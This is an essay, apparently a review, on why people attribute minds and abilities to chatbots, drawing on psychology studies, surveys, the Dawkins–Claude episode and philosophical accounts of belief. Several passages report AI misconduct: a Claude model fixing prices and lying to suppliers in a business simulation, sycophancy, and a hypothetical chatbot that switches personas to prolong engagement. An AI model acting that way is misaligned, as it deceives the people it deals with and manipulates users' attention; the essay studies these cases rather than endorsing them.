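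Other researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for them because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. These two reasons lead to different forecasts, since chatbots will stop being new but will probably keep giving rich cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another possibility, that people who use such systems a lot gradually develop separate social habits for them. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans in a task designed to measure consideration, which would fit this possibility.

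### Knowledge, control and company

The social-actor experiments do not explain why some people talk to their cars and others don't. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise. It has three factors, one to do with what people know and two with what they want.

The knowledge factor, called elicited agent knowledge, is that people know far more about human beings than about any other kind of agent. When something behaves in a way that needs explaining, this knowledge comes to mind first. People then correct their first impression if they know something more suitable and have the time and motivation to apply it. The woman in the museum exchange has heard thousands of human apologies and has probably never heard of post-training. The chat window also looks much like the one she uses to write to her friends. Both make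 it easy for her to start from what she knows about people and hard to correct her first impression.

Effectance is the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. Explaining a thing's behavior by beliefs and desires gives people a way to predict what it will do, so they should do this more often when the thing is puzzling or when a lot depends on it. In a 2010 study by Waytz and colleagues, people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. Chatbots can be similarly puzzling. A user who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers may decide that the chatbot was not paying attention the first time.

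The remaining factor, sociality, is the wish for company. Lonely people should be more likely to find a companion in something that isn't human, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in conversations between assistants and users simulated by language models. Simulated users assigned attachment anxiety, roughly a fear that other people will leave, attributed a mind to the assistant more often, by 2 to 24 percentage points depending on the model playing the user. This result shows how models portray anxious people, and real anxious people might behave differently.

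The theory is more useful for explaining differences between people than for predicting what will happen as chatbots improve. A better chatbot resembles a person more closely, which should bring users' knowledge of humans to mind more readily. It also makes fewer baffling mistakes, which should reduce users' need to explain its behavior. Because the theory does not specify the relative strength of these factors, it is consistent with either a rise or a fall in people's tendency to treat chatbots as having minds.

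### The cues in a conversation

People use language to share thoughts, so a fluent sentence is normally a sign that somebody had a thought. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, argues that this association may be almost impossible to override. She cites research suggesting that even infants often treat the ability to communicate as a better sign of an agent than a lifelike appearance. In a survey she describes, people anthropomorphised ChatGPT more after reading real transcripts, even though the researchers had told them that an LLM produced the text. However, besides fluent language, a transcript also contains replies that fit the questions, and often an "I" and some friendly remarks.

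Psychologists call a reply contingent when it depends on what the other person has just done. In a 1998 experiment by Susan Johnson and colleagues, 12-month-olds met a furry object about the size of a small dog. If it had beeped and flashed in response to the infants' own sounds and movements, they later turned to look where it "looked", even when it had no face. They did not do this when a faceless object had beeped and flashed at random. ELIZA probably owed much of its effect to contingency, since its sentences contained little beyond what the user had typed. But contingency may not be enough for onlookers. Jonathan Beier and Susan Carey found in 2014 that whether infants and adults took such an object for an agent depended partly on how the person interacting with it behaved. With a chatbot, the person interacting is the user herself, and the product's design has her address it in whole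 sentences from the start.

First-person speech by chatbots is often criticized, but the evidence about its effects is mixed. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) lists "I think" among the cues she expects to have a strong effect, and suggests replacing it with "The model outputs". She also reports an experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues with 2,165 participants, in which giving an LLM a synthetic voice made people rate it as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Changing the first-person pronouns affected trust only in some contexts. The word "I" may matter less than what follows it, since "I found three results" suggests much less of a personality than "I should have checked".

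*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang and Yun, 2025) compared eight features of chatbot text, including fluency, empathy and knowledge. In the study, 123 people judged 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The model seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious in passages that focused on knowledge. In the museum exchange, the answer "Monday" only gives information, while the apology combines reflection ("I confused it with another museum") with regret. If these results apply to that exchange, the chatbot seemed most like a person when it explained its mistake.

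These averages hide disagreement. *AI models as consciousness attributors* notes that in the same research, a given cue made a passage seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. For example, an emotional reply can move one reader but seem fake to another. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that when an AI system said outright that it had feelings, this had little effect on whether people believed it, and they tended to regard the statement as pretence. A chatbot may therefore be more convincing when it shows a feeling in passing than when it claims to have one.

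A name and a voice suggest an individual, and often a gender and an age. The voice result from Cohn and colleagues is fairly direct evidence. Direct evidence about names is harder to find because researchers tend to add several features at once. Macrine cites an experiment in which people trusted an automated system more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, but this doesn't show how much the name contributed. Users can also name a chatbot themselves.

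Some cues come from outside the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that watching a short video that presented LLMs as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them. Warmth may matter less than designers assume. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, an assistant instructed to agree with and flatter the user attributed a mind to itself far more often, but the simulated users did not attribute one to it any more than without those instructions.

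### When only living things could talk

Macrine proposes a reason why these cues work together and why knowing better doesn't help. She argues that until recently, anything that held a fluent conversation had a living body that kept itself alive, could be hurt, and persisted from one day to the next. Humans evolved in a world where this connection had no important exceptions. Puppets, masks, letters and recordings are only partial exceptions, because each has a living person behind it and can't keep up an unscripted conversation without one. Chatbots can keep up such a conversation with no person behind them, and Macrine calls the result the "Embodied Hijack".

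Bayes' rule shows how strong such an inference could be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an unseen source is a living agent, and that a living agent would reply fluently half the time. If lifeless things almost never reply fluently, say once in 10,000 times, one fluent reply raises the chance of a living agent to 99.8%, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 is much larger than 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. If lifeless things replied fluently as often as living ones, the chance would stay at 10%. On Macrine's account, a user who reads about LLMs learns that the second calculation now applies, but her immediate impressions still follow the first.

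If this is right, users' reactions will depend on the cues a system gives, whatever they believe about it. Macrine describes an experiment that could test this. Everyone would use the same language model and agree beforehand that it has no inner life. Half would receive only text from it, while for the other half it would also have a voice and speak in the first person. When asked afterwards whether it has a mind, both groups should give much the same answer. But those who heard the voice should disclose more about themselves, follow its advice more readily and differ in how quickly they correct or excuse its errors. If these reactions matched people's stated beliefs instead, or were the same in both groups, that would count against the hypothesis.

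Macrine's article proposes a hypothesis, and *Frontiers in Psychology* classes it as "Hypothesis and Theory". She supports her case with other people's studies, some of which fit it less well than she suggests. For example, she says that surveys in which people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT are exactly what her account predicts. But those surveys record what people say they believe, and her account is about reactions that persist when people believe the opposite. Someone who says that ChatGPT is conscious and also treats it as conscious shows no conflict between belief and reaction.

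Macrine's hypothesis is also closer to Reeves and Nass's than she allows, since they too argued that an ancient brain reacts automatically to social cues that once came only from living things. Heyselaar's replication shows that such an argument can sound convincing and still predict the wrong result. Macrine can fairly reply that a desktop computer displaying a quiz gives only a few of these cues, while her prediction is about systems that give nearly all of them. Her proposed experiment, or one like it, is therefore still needed.

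### What people attribute

People may think a chatbot has some mental capacities but not others, such as the ability to plan but not to enjoy things, so asking only whether they think it has a mind is too crude. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities such as feeling pain and remembering. They then used a statistical method to sort the capacities into two groups whose ratings rose and fell together. The first, experience, covers feeling and awareness, and the second covers thinking, planning and self-control. Many psychologists call the second group "agency", but researchers who study chatbots also call it "intelligence".

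Later studies usually have participants rate a single system on a list of such capacities and average the answers within each group. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises the typical result: people grant machines some ability to think and plan but little or no ability to feel. An experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggests that attributing thought to an LLM and attributing feeling to it have different effects on whether people follow its advice.

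People may consider a chatbot intelligent without thinking that it acts on its own initiative, although the word "agency" can suggest both. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine consulting an LLM about moral dilemmas. Participants who thought of the LLM as human-like or alive were more likely to see it as acting independently and with intentions, but those who thought of it as intelligent were not. Because participants only imagined the conversation, this may not apply to people actually using a chatbot.

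Discussions of whether people think chatbots are conscious usually start with a survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. They asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds gave an answer above the bottom of the scale. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* overstates this result by citing it as evidence that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, the median answer was only 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who answered 5 counts towards the two-thirds, but may just have been reluctant to rule anything out.

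More recent surveys ask different questions, and their results are hard to line up.

- *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* reports that people rate AI systems well below humans and other mammals in their capacity for feelings, and in most cases below insects such as ants.
- *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public for the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. For 2024 the median answers were 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public.
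- ScienceAlert cites a survey in which roughly one in three chatbot users said they had at some point thought their chatbot might be conscious.

One in three is a large share of people to have wondered, but someone who has wondered could still give a rating of 5 out of 100. None of these figures shows that most people are confident that chatbots feel anything. The wording also differs too much for the figures to show whether such attributions have become more common since 2023.

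The surveys are more consistent about who attributes consciousness. Colombatto and Fleming found higher ratings among people who used ChatGPT more often. Kang and Yun found the same for frequent chatbot users, and also for people who knew more about LLMs. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review from 2026, describes this as a general pattern. Heyselaar's explanation implies the opposite, that the impression of a mind wears off with familiarity. But people who already sense a mind in chatbots may enjoy them more and therefore use them more. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate this from an effect of use itself. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale outline a study of how repeated use changes such beliefs, but they do not yet have results.

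### Whether users mean it

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind the statement that a chatbot is conscious, some of which involve no belief at all. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, markets it as an "empathetic friend" while stating on its website that it is not sentient, which the paper calls strategic pretence. Survey participants may give the answer they think the researchers expect. Enthusiasts may say that AI is conscious to show which side they are on, much as voters sometimes endorse wild claims about a politician they dislike.

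Other attitudes affect how the person herself thinks. The table applies four of them, and ordinary shorthand, to a woman who says her chatbot is sorry.

| Attitude | What she means | Her answer if someone asks whether it really feels regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | It wrote an apology | No |
| Make-believe | For the length of the conversation, she is dealing with someone who regrets the mistake | No, once she stops to think |
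| Acceptance | It might feel regret, so she will act as though it does | She doesn't know |
| Belief | It feels regret | Yes, but good evidence would change her mind |
| Biased belief | It feels regret | Yes, and she finds reasons to dismiss evidence against it |

The paper also describes a category between acceptance and belief. A user might sincerely say that chatbots are conscious but associate them with words like "unaware" in a test of quick reactions. Another might deny that a chatbot has feelings and then feel guilty for insulting it. Macrine predicts a similar conflict. Delusions are at the far end of the list, because they resist overwhelming evidence and damage the person's life. According to the paper, studies of whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied entirely on self-reports, so they cannot distinguish most of these attitudes.

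The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer developed the make-believe option into a theory of social robots in 2023. They argue that people treat such a robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a puppet or an actor playing Hamlet. The robot is a plastic, battery-powered object that depicts a character, who may be cheerful or shy. People can talk to the character and feel sorry for it while knowing what the object is, and they can switch their attention between the two, as a theatre audience does when it cries at Ophelia's death and then applauds the actress.

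Clark and Fischer wrote about robots, but their view extends naturally to chatbots. It would explain why people thank a chatbot and then close the window in the middle of its reply. It also fits the finding that people took an AI system's claim to have feelings as pretence, and it resembles Marks and colleagues' comparison of the Assistant to a character in a story. If their view is right, much of what looks like a mistaken belief that chatbots have minds is people's ordinary ability to engage with fiction.

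A chatbot differs from a play in ways that make it easier to forget that the character is a depiction. Users plan trips around what a chatbot tells them about museums, but theatre audiences don't do the same with what Hamlet says about Denmark. Clark and Fischer explain this by saying that people also keep in mind who is responsible for a depiction. A guest can believe what a hotel's reception robot says about breakfast because the hotel is responsible for it. With a general chatbot, it is less clear who is responsible for a given sentence. There is also no curtain or stage to remind users where the fiction ends, and the character will discuss their real jobs and marriages. The theory shows that people can treat a chatbot as a depiction, but questionnaires have not established how many do so, or for how long at a time.

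### Richard Dawkins and Claudia

People who know a lot about computers can also sincerely believe that a chatbot has a mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's language model LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient, even though he had much better access to the technology than ordinary users do. Google rejected the claim.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, a longtime critic of belief without evidence, came close to the same conclusion in May 2026. *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (UnHerd, 2026) begins with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by whether a questioner could tell them from people. Turing imagined asking a machine for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote Dawkins one in seconds, then others in the styles of Burns, Kipling and several more poets. If such machines are not conscious, Dawkins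 asks, "what more could it possibly take to convince you that they are?"

This is a considered argument, even if a reader rejects it. Half a century earlier, in *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins had speculated that consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world includes a model of itself, and had suggested that the same could happen in computers. The rest of the episode looks more like the ordinary social response. He called his instance of Claude "Claudia" and gave it the manuscript of his novel. According to Hoskin, in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, Dawkins was so impressed by its reading of the novel that he typed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" ScienceAlert quotes him as saying that he hid his doubts from it "for fear of hurting her feelings". ThePrint reports that his own title for the article referred to "my friend Claudia".

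Some of this could be playful, as the exclamation mark after the line about her feelings suggests. But Dawkins was probably not just using shorthand, because he published an argument that the literal claim may be true. He was not certain that Claude was conscious, though, and seems to have been somewhere between taking the idea seriously and believing it.

His critics mostly objected to his inferring what Claude feels from what it can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of confusing intelligence with consciousness, a distinction close to the one people usually make when they rate machines. His friend Jerry Coyne, also a biologist, wrote in *Dawkins* (2026), a post on Why Evolution Is True, that consciousness requires sensations such as pain and joy, which a program surely lacks. Coyne admitted in the same passage that it is hard to be sure even other people have these sensations.

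When Hoskin interviewed him that autumn and asked whether he still believed it, Dawkins said, "I don't know", and that he had "perhaps foolishly stuck my neck out". He accepted that most chatbots deny being conscious and that they came about very differently from animals. But he still asked the many sceptics who expect some future machine to be conscious what that machine could do, beyond what Claude already does, to persuade them. This may suggest that he hadn't simply been carried away by a charming conversation.

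## When an attribution to a chatbot counts as a mistake

Dawkins's critics thought he was mistaken, but neither side could name a test that would settle the matter. Since nobody can yet show whether a chatbot is conscious, researchers who counted every attribution of consciousness as an error would be assuming that the critics are right. Attributions of belief and desire are only a little easier to judge. The woman in the museum exchange concluded that the chatbot had believed the museum closed on Mondays, and philosophers disagree about what would make her right.

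Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sorts their positions by two questions: whether chatbots really have mental states, and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. He sets consciousness aside and considers only the minimum that folk psychology needs, mainly beliefs, desires and intentions. His three frameworks lead to different judgments of the woman's conclusion.

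- **Mindless machines:** the chatbot never believed anything about the museum, and she should not talk as if it had.
- **Mere roleplay:** it believed nothing, but talking as if it had is a useful way to follow and anticipate what it writes.
- **Minimal cognitive agents:** it may really have had something like a belief about the museum, though probably no feelings about getting it wrong.

### Mindless machines

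Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, and Gary Marcus, who later criticised Dawkins, defended the first position when GPT-4 was new. In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, they call attributing a mental life to chatbots "overattribution" and compare it to the belief that Furbies, furry electronic toys, were learning language, when the makers had programmed the new words in advance. Their two main reasons are that a language model only computes the probabilities of word sequences, without anything like human comprehension, and that it has no consistent beliefs, since it contradicts itself about whether it understands language.

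Shevlin thinks that arguments like the first one move too quickly from the premise that word prediction fully explains a chatbot's output to the conclusion that there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. He replies with David Marr's point about vision that one can usually describe an information-processing system at several levels. The human sense of temperature, for example, monitors whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. It does this by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and nerve cells carry those signals. A complete account of the nerve cells would not show that a shivering woman doesn't feel cold. Similarly, a complete account of word prediction would not by itself show that a chatbot has no beliefs.

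Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system trained to predict text could come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce.

These replies remove one argument for the mindless-machines view but do not refute the view itself. Shevlin also concedes that the inner workings matter for some mental states. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they can do tasks for which most people use them, such as working out how an object would look if it were turned. Psychologists conclude that these people do the tasks without mental images, not that they have an unusual kind of mental image. Shevlin calls concepts like mental imagery "deep" because they apply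 only when the right mechanism is at work, and he thinks pain and emotion are deep too. Belief and desire are comparatively "shallow", since people attribute them based mostly on behaviour. By this reasoning, the woman has less justification for saying that the chatbot is sorry than for saying that it thought the museum closed on Mondays.

Other arguments for the view do not depend on word prediction being a complete explanation. One is that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer that such a system is connected to them indirectly, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model. They add that the argument does not apply to models that also take in images.

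Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning. Their premises are that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that LLMs cannot plausibly have the right ones. Some philosophers would reject the first premise and say that the chatbot's "Monday" can mean Monday because the chatbot takes part in a language that people already share. The second premise is a claim about the mental states of LLMs, so the argument cannot settle whether LLMs have the required intentions for someone who doubts that premise.

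Luccioni and Marcus's point about inconsistency is harder to answer than any of these. It is also a problem for people who think chatbots have beliefs.

### The role-play account

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wanted to keep using words like "knows" and "thinks", which are hard to avoid, without taking them literally. They proposed that a chatbot plays a character who knows and thinks things. Their account describes what the chatbot is doing, whereas Clark and Fischer's theory of depiction describes how people regard a robot.

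The comparison with an actor is only approximate, and Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain why. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but it only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If she then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have had one in mind from the start. They add that a chatbot could avoid this by writing an object down in a hidden monologue. They think the character, like the object in the game, is not fixed in advance but becomes more definite as the conversation goes on.

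Their account still allows for different kinds of falsehood, which they suggest telling apart by generating an answer to the same question many times. The answers will vary widely if the chatbot is making something up, but hardly at all if it has wrong information from its training. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say every time that France are the champions. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but its story will change with what the listener knows. If it were playing a dishonest car dealer, for instance, it would lie about a car's age only to buyers who don't know it. If the woman generated ten fresh answers about the museum, getting "Monday" every time would point to bad information, while a mixture of days would suggest that the chatbot was guessing.

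In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Shevlin argues that in role-play, a real person's intentions normally explain what the character does. He gives the example of two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Callum can predict Roberta's character, a Ruthless Queen, because they share an idea of what the Queen is like. He would also say that Roberta herself wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time. Shevlin asks why predictions based on a chatbot's character succeed if there is nobody behind the character.

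One answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing, and a recognisable character appears without anyone intending it. Shevlin finds this plausible for models that have had only pre-training, which tend to drift from one voice to another. He finds it less plausible for current assistants, which keep a fairly steady personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models with only pre-training, and said it was unclear how well their account would fit models trained further.

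Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible answers. At one extreme, the LLM is an agent with alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. At the other, it resembles a simulation engine with no goals, and any goals belong to the Assistant. They doubt the first extreme, partly because trained models show few signs of having goals outside a chat. For example, when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem.

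### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Dennett thought that attributions which predict well are true, although his intentional stance can sound like another form of make-believe. According to Shevlin, Dennett held that the method works because it picks out "real patterns" that people would miss if they didn't attribute beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Robert Stalnaker defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Telling the woman "Monday" would have helped her if the museum had closed on Mondays. If the chatbot's other answers fit the same pattern, an interpretationist can say that it wanted to help and had a false belief.

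*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 forum post, applies the view to chatbots using an example from Dennett. He wrote that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would certainly have beliefs and desires, whatever they were like inside. The post argues that people should judge LLMs by their behaviour in the same way.

Philosophers who follow Jerry Fodor reject interpretationism. They think beliefs are particular structures inside a system that cause its behaviour, so something could act exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. Another common objection is that interpretationism counts too many things as having beliefs, including chess computers. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while an LLM has belief-like states about almost everything people write about and can combine them in new ways.

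Two readers' comments on the forum post are more relevant to ordinary users. One reader points out that people say a thermostat "wants" to keep the room warm without expecting it to plan for the winter. They use the same word for a friend but with different expectations, and they would have to learn which expectations suit a chatbot. The other reader objects that LLMs still have "shocking gaps", such as invented facts, where predictions based on beliefs and desires fail. This is a serious objection for an interpretationist, who holds that such attributions are only as good as the predictions they support.

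### Looking inside the model

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether LLMs have internal states that represent the world and whether LLMs have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained a much simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the activity directly and see whether the model's output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that LLMs represent the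 world.

A belief needs more than this, because a model can represent the sentence "the museum closes on Mondays" without treating it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth and set four conditions for calling it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives the same verdict when someone rewords a sentence, and the opposite verdict when someone negates it.
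- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that early attempts to find a uniform internal marker of truth in LLMs failed. One probe identified true statements more than 80% of the time, but its training examples included no negative sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Another team found that a model seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against a uniform marker. These tests date from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for newer models. The probes could also be at fault, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein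 leave open whether any LLM meets their conditions for belief.

The evidence on dispositions is also mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein are impressed by coding agents, which are LLMs that write and test software over many steps. These agents divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, and revise it when something fails. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that, on many theories of belief and desire, such agents can have both. One reason it gives is that the agents store their beliefs and plans as English sentences, which their designers meant to work roughly as beliefs and desires do in folk psychology. Whether these sentences do work that way has to be checked against the agents' behavior.

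Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires, because slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a good deal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Neither reply would reassure the woman, because the agent that promised to be more careful about museums will not be there next week if the first is right, and may have made the promise to please her if the second is right.

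Marks and colleagues report more recent signs of stability. Researchers have found "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Strengthening a pattern strengthens the trait. Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis" is a similar pattern for the Assistant character as a whole. They found that the character is close to helpful human professionals on this axis by default, but that emotional conversations can move the model away from that position, so a user who talks about her troubles may be changing the personality she is relying on.

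Marks and colleagues also tested whether a model's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had evidently produced a preference that also affected text outside the Assistant's turns.

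### Four things that "what the chatbot wants" can mean

People who agree that chatbots can have desires may still mean different things by "what the chatbot wants". The phrase can refer to what training rewarded, what the persona says it wants, what the operator instructed or what benefits the company.

Suppose a man pays a monthly fee to talk to a character called Mia on a companion app. At midnight he tells her he is going to bed because he has a job interview in the morning. Mia replies that she wants him to be well rested, then asks what he is most nervous about. The table shows one way the four senses could differ in this invented example.

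| Sense of "wants" | In this example |
|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Replies after which test users went on writing |
| What the persona professes | That he should get a good night's sleep |
| What the operator instructed | Stay affectionate, and end every message with a question |
| What the company gains | His fee next month; a longer chat tonight only adds to its computing costs |

If the man goes by what Mia claims, he will expect her to say good night and nothing more. Someone who had read the operator's instructions would have predicted the question. Knowing what training rewarded would help in situations the instructions do not cover, but not always, because a model does not always learn what its developers meant to reward. The company's interests are a poor guide to Mia's next sentence, but they may help explain why the app has an affectionate character or why its price goes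 up. They affect the conversation only through the company's decisions about training, instructions and the product.

Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the difference between the first two senses would be especially hard to see. If developers trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch between personas until it found one that held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then tend to prolong conversations even if none of its characters wanted to. Mia's wish for the man to sleep could be a consistent part of her character, and he could still learn little from it about what the system will do.

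Real companion apps make these senses harder to distinguish. Shevlin says apps like Replika are often designed to weaken the detachment with which people treat fictional characters. His example is Celeste, a Replika character who told her user she could perceive sights, sounds and touch. A user who has stopped thinking of such a character as fictional has little reason to ask what else might be shaping her replies.

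### A standard based on predictions

Researchers studying users' mistakes cannot wait for philosophers to agree about belief. Under a more modest standard, an attribution misleads a user when the predictions she draws from it fail. One failed prediction is not enough, since predictions about friends also fail when they forget their promises. The attribution should lead to worse predictions than another method available to her, such as finding out whether the app stores notes between conversations.

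People who disagree about whether chatbots have minds can all accept that an attribution is a mistake when it leads to bad predictions. Luccioni and Marcus think the attributions are false, but much of the harm they fear comes from bad predictions, as when someone takes unsound medical advice because she thinks the chatbot is a reliable adviser. Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of role-play partly because it helps people predict what chatbots do. For Dennett, predictive success is what justifies an attribution. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, but they require those beliefs to guide its output, so knowing them should help people predict that output.

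In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending business in its offices. The model, nicknamed Claudius, said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Philosophers could disagree about whether Claudius believed this or intended to do it, but on any of their theories, a customer who expected the delivery would have been wrong.

An attribution can be true and still mislead. Suppose the chatbot really believed the museum closed on Mondays and changed its mind when the woman corrected it. She would probably infer that it will say Tuesday if she asks again next week. But unless the product has saved the correction, she may well get "Monday" again. A false attribution can also be harmless, as when someone says that a chatbot "wants" a clearer question, rewrites the question, and gets a better answer.

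The standard counts failed predictions, so it misses one kind of mistake that many people would care about. The man with the companion app could believe that Mia loves him, find that all his predictions about her come true, and still be wrong about something very important to him. The standard also can't be used to determine whether the chatbot in the museum exchange felt regret, only whether expecting regret to make the chatbot more careful is a good way to predict its answers.

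### Attributing too little

People who attribute too little to a chatbot can also make bad predictions. Someone who has heard that LLMs are "just autocomplete" might expect them to do well only on material they have already seen. Othello-GPT is a counterexample. Othello has four possible opening moves, and researchers trained the model only on games that began with three of them. It played games that began with the fourth opening as well as the others. Someone who thinks that software cannot pursue a goal will also be surprised when a coding agent tries a second plan after its first one fails.

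Such surprises can be harmful when a chatbot can act. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot literally intends to deceive anyone, but they point out that its role-play has real consequences if it has access to e-mail or a bank account, and that a user who has sent it money will not be consoled to hear that it was only playing a part. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, which had to run a business for maximum profit, agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A business owner who reasoned that a program cannot really want a profit would have seen no need to check what it was telling suppliers.

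## Mistakes about what a chatbot knows and can do

The woman in the museum exchange still supposed that the chatbot knew the city's museums fairly well after it gave her a wrong closing day. If she next asks it about a train connection, a tax form or a rash on her arm, she has to guess how good it will be at each. She would judge a person's abilities by what she had already seen them do. A colleague who cannot work out 15% of 200 will probably not be much help with a mortgage, and one who reads medieval Latin can probably spell. If she judges a chatbot the same way, she may expect too much of it on some tasks and too little on others.

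### What people infer from an easy mistake

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) describe this way of judging people as the "Ability Model", which they adapt from the theory behind standardised tests. It assumes that each person has a level of ability in a field and each task has a level of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everyone does better on easier tasks. Failing an easy task is also stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one.

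Suppose someone is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong people solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak people solve 60% and 20%. Strong people therefore get an easy problem wrong 5% of the time and weak people 40% of the time. If the person gets one wrong, by Bayes' rule the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. If the problem had been hard, the failure rates would be 40% and 80%, and the chance would fall only to about 33%. An observer can use the updated chance to estimate how well the person will do on the next problem.

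| What the observer has seen | Chance that the person is strong | Expected success on another easy problem | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 78% | 40% |
| An easy problem wrong | 11% | 64% | 24% |
| A hard problem wrong | 33% | 72% | 33% |
| An easy problem right | 61% | 81% | 45% |
| A hard problem right | 75% | 86% | 50% |

Suppose the observer is judging an AI system that is as likely to solve problems people find hard as problems they find easy. A strong system of this kind solves 80% of all problems and a weak one 40%. A failure on either kind of problem should lower the chance she gives to the system being strong from 50% to 25%, and she should then expect it to solve half of the remaining problems of either kind. If she instead uses the figures for people after seeing it fail one easy problem, she will expect it to solve 24% of hard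 problems and 64% of easy ones, which is too low for the hard problems and too high for the easy ones. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that problems that are hard for people are also harder for the system.

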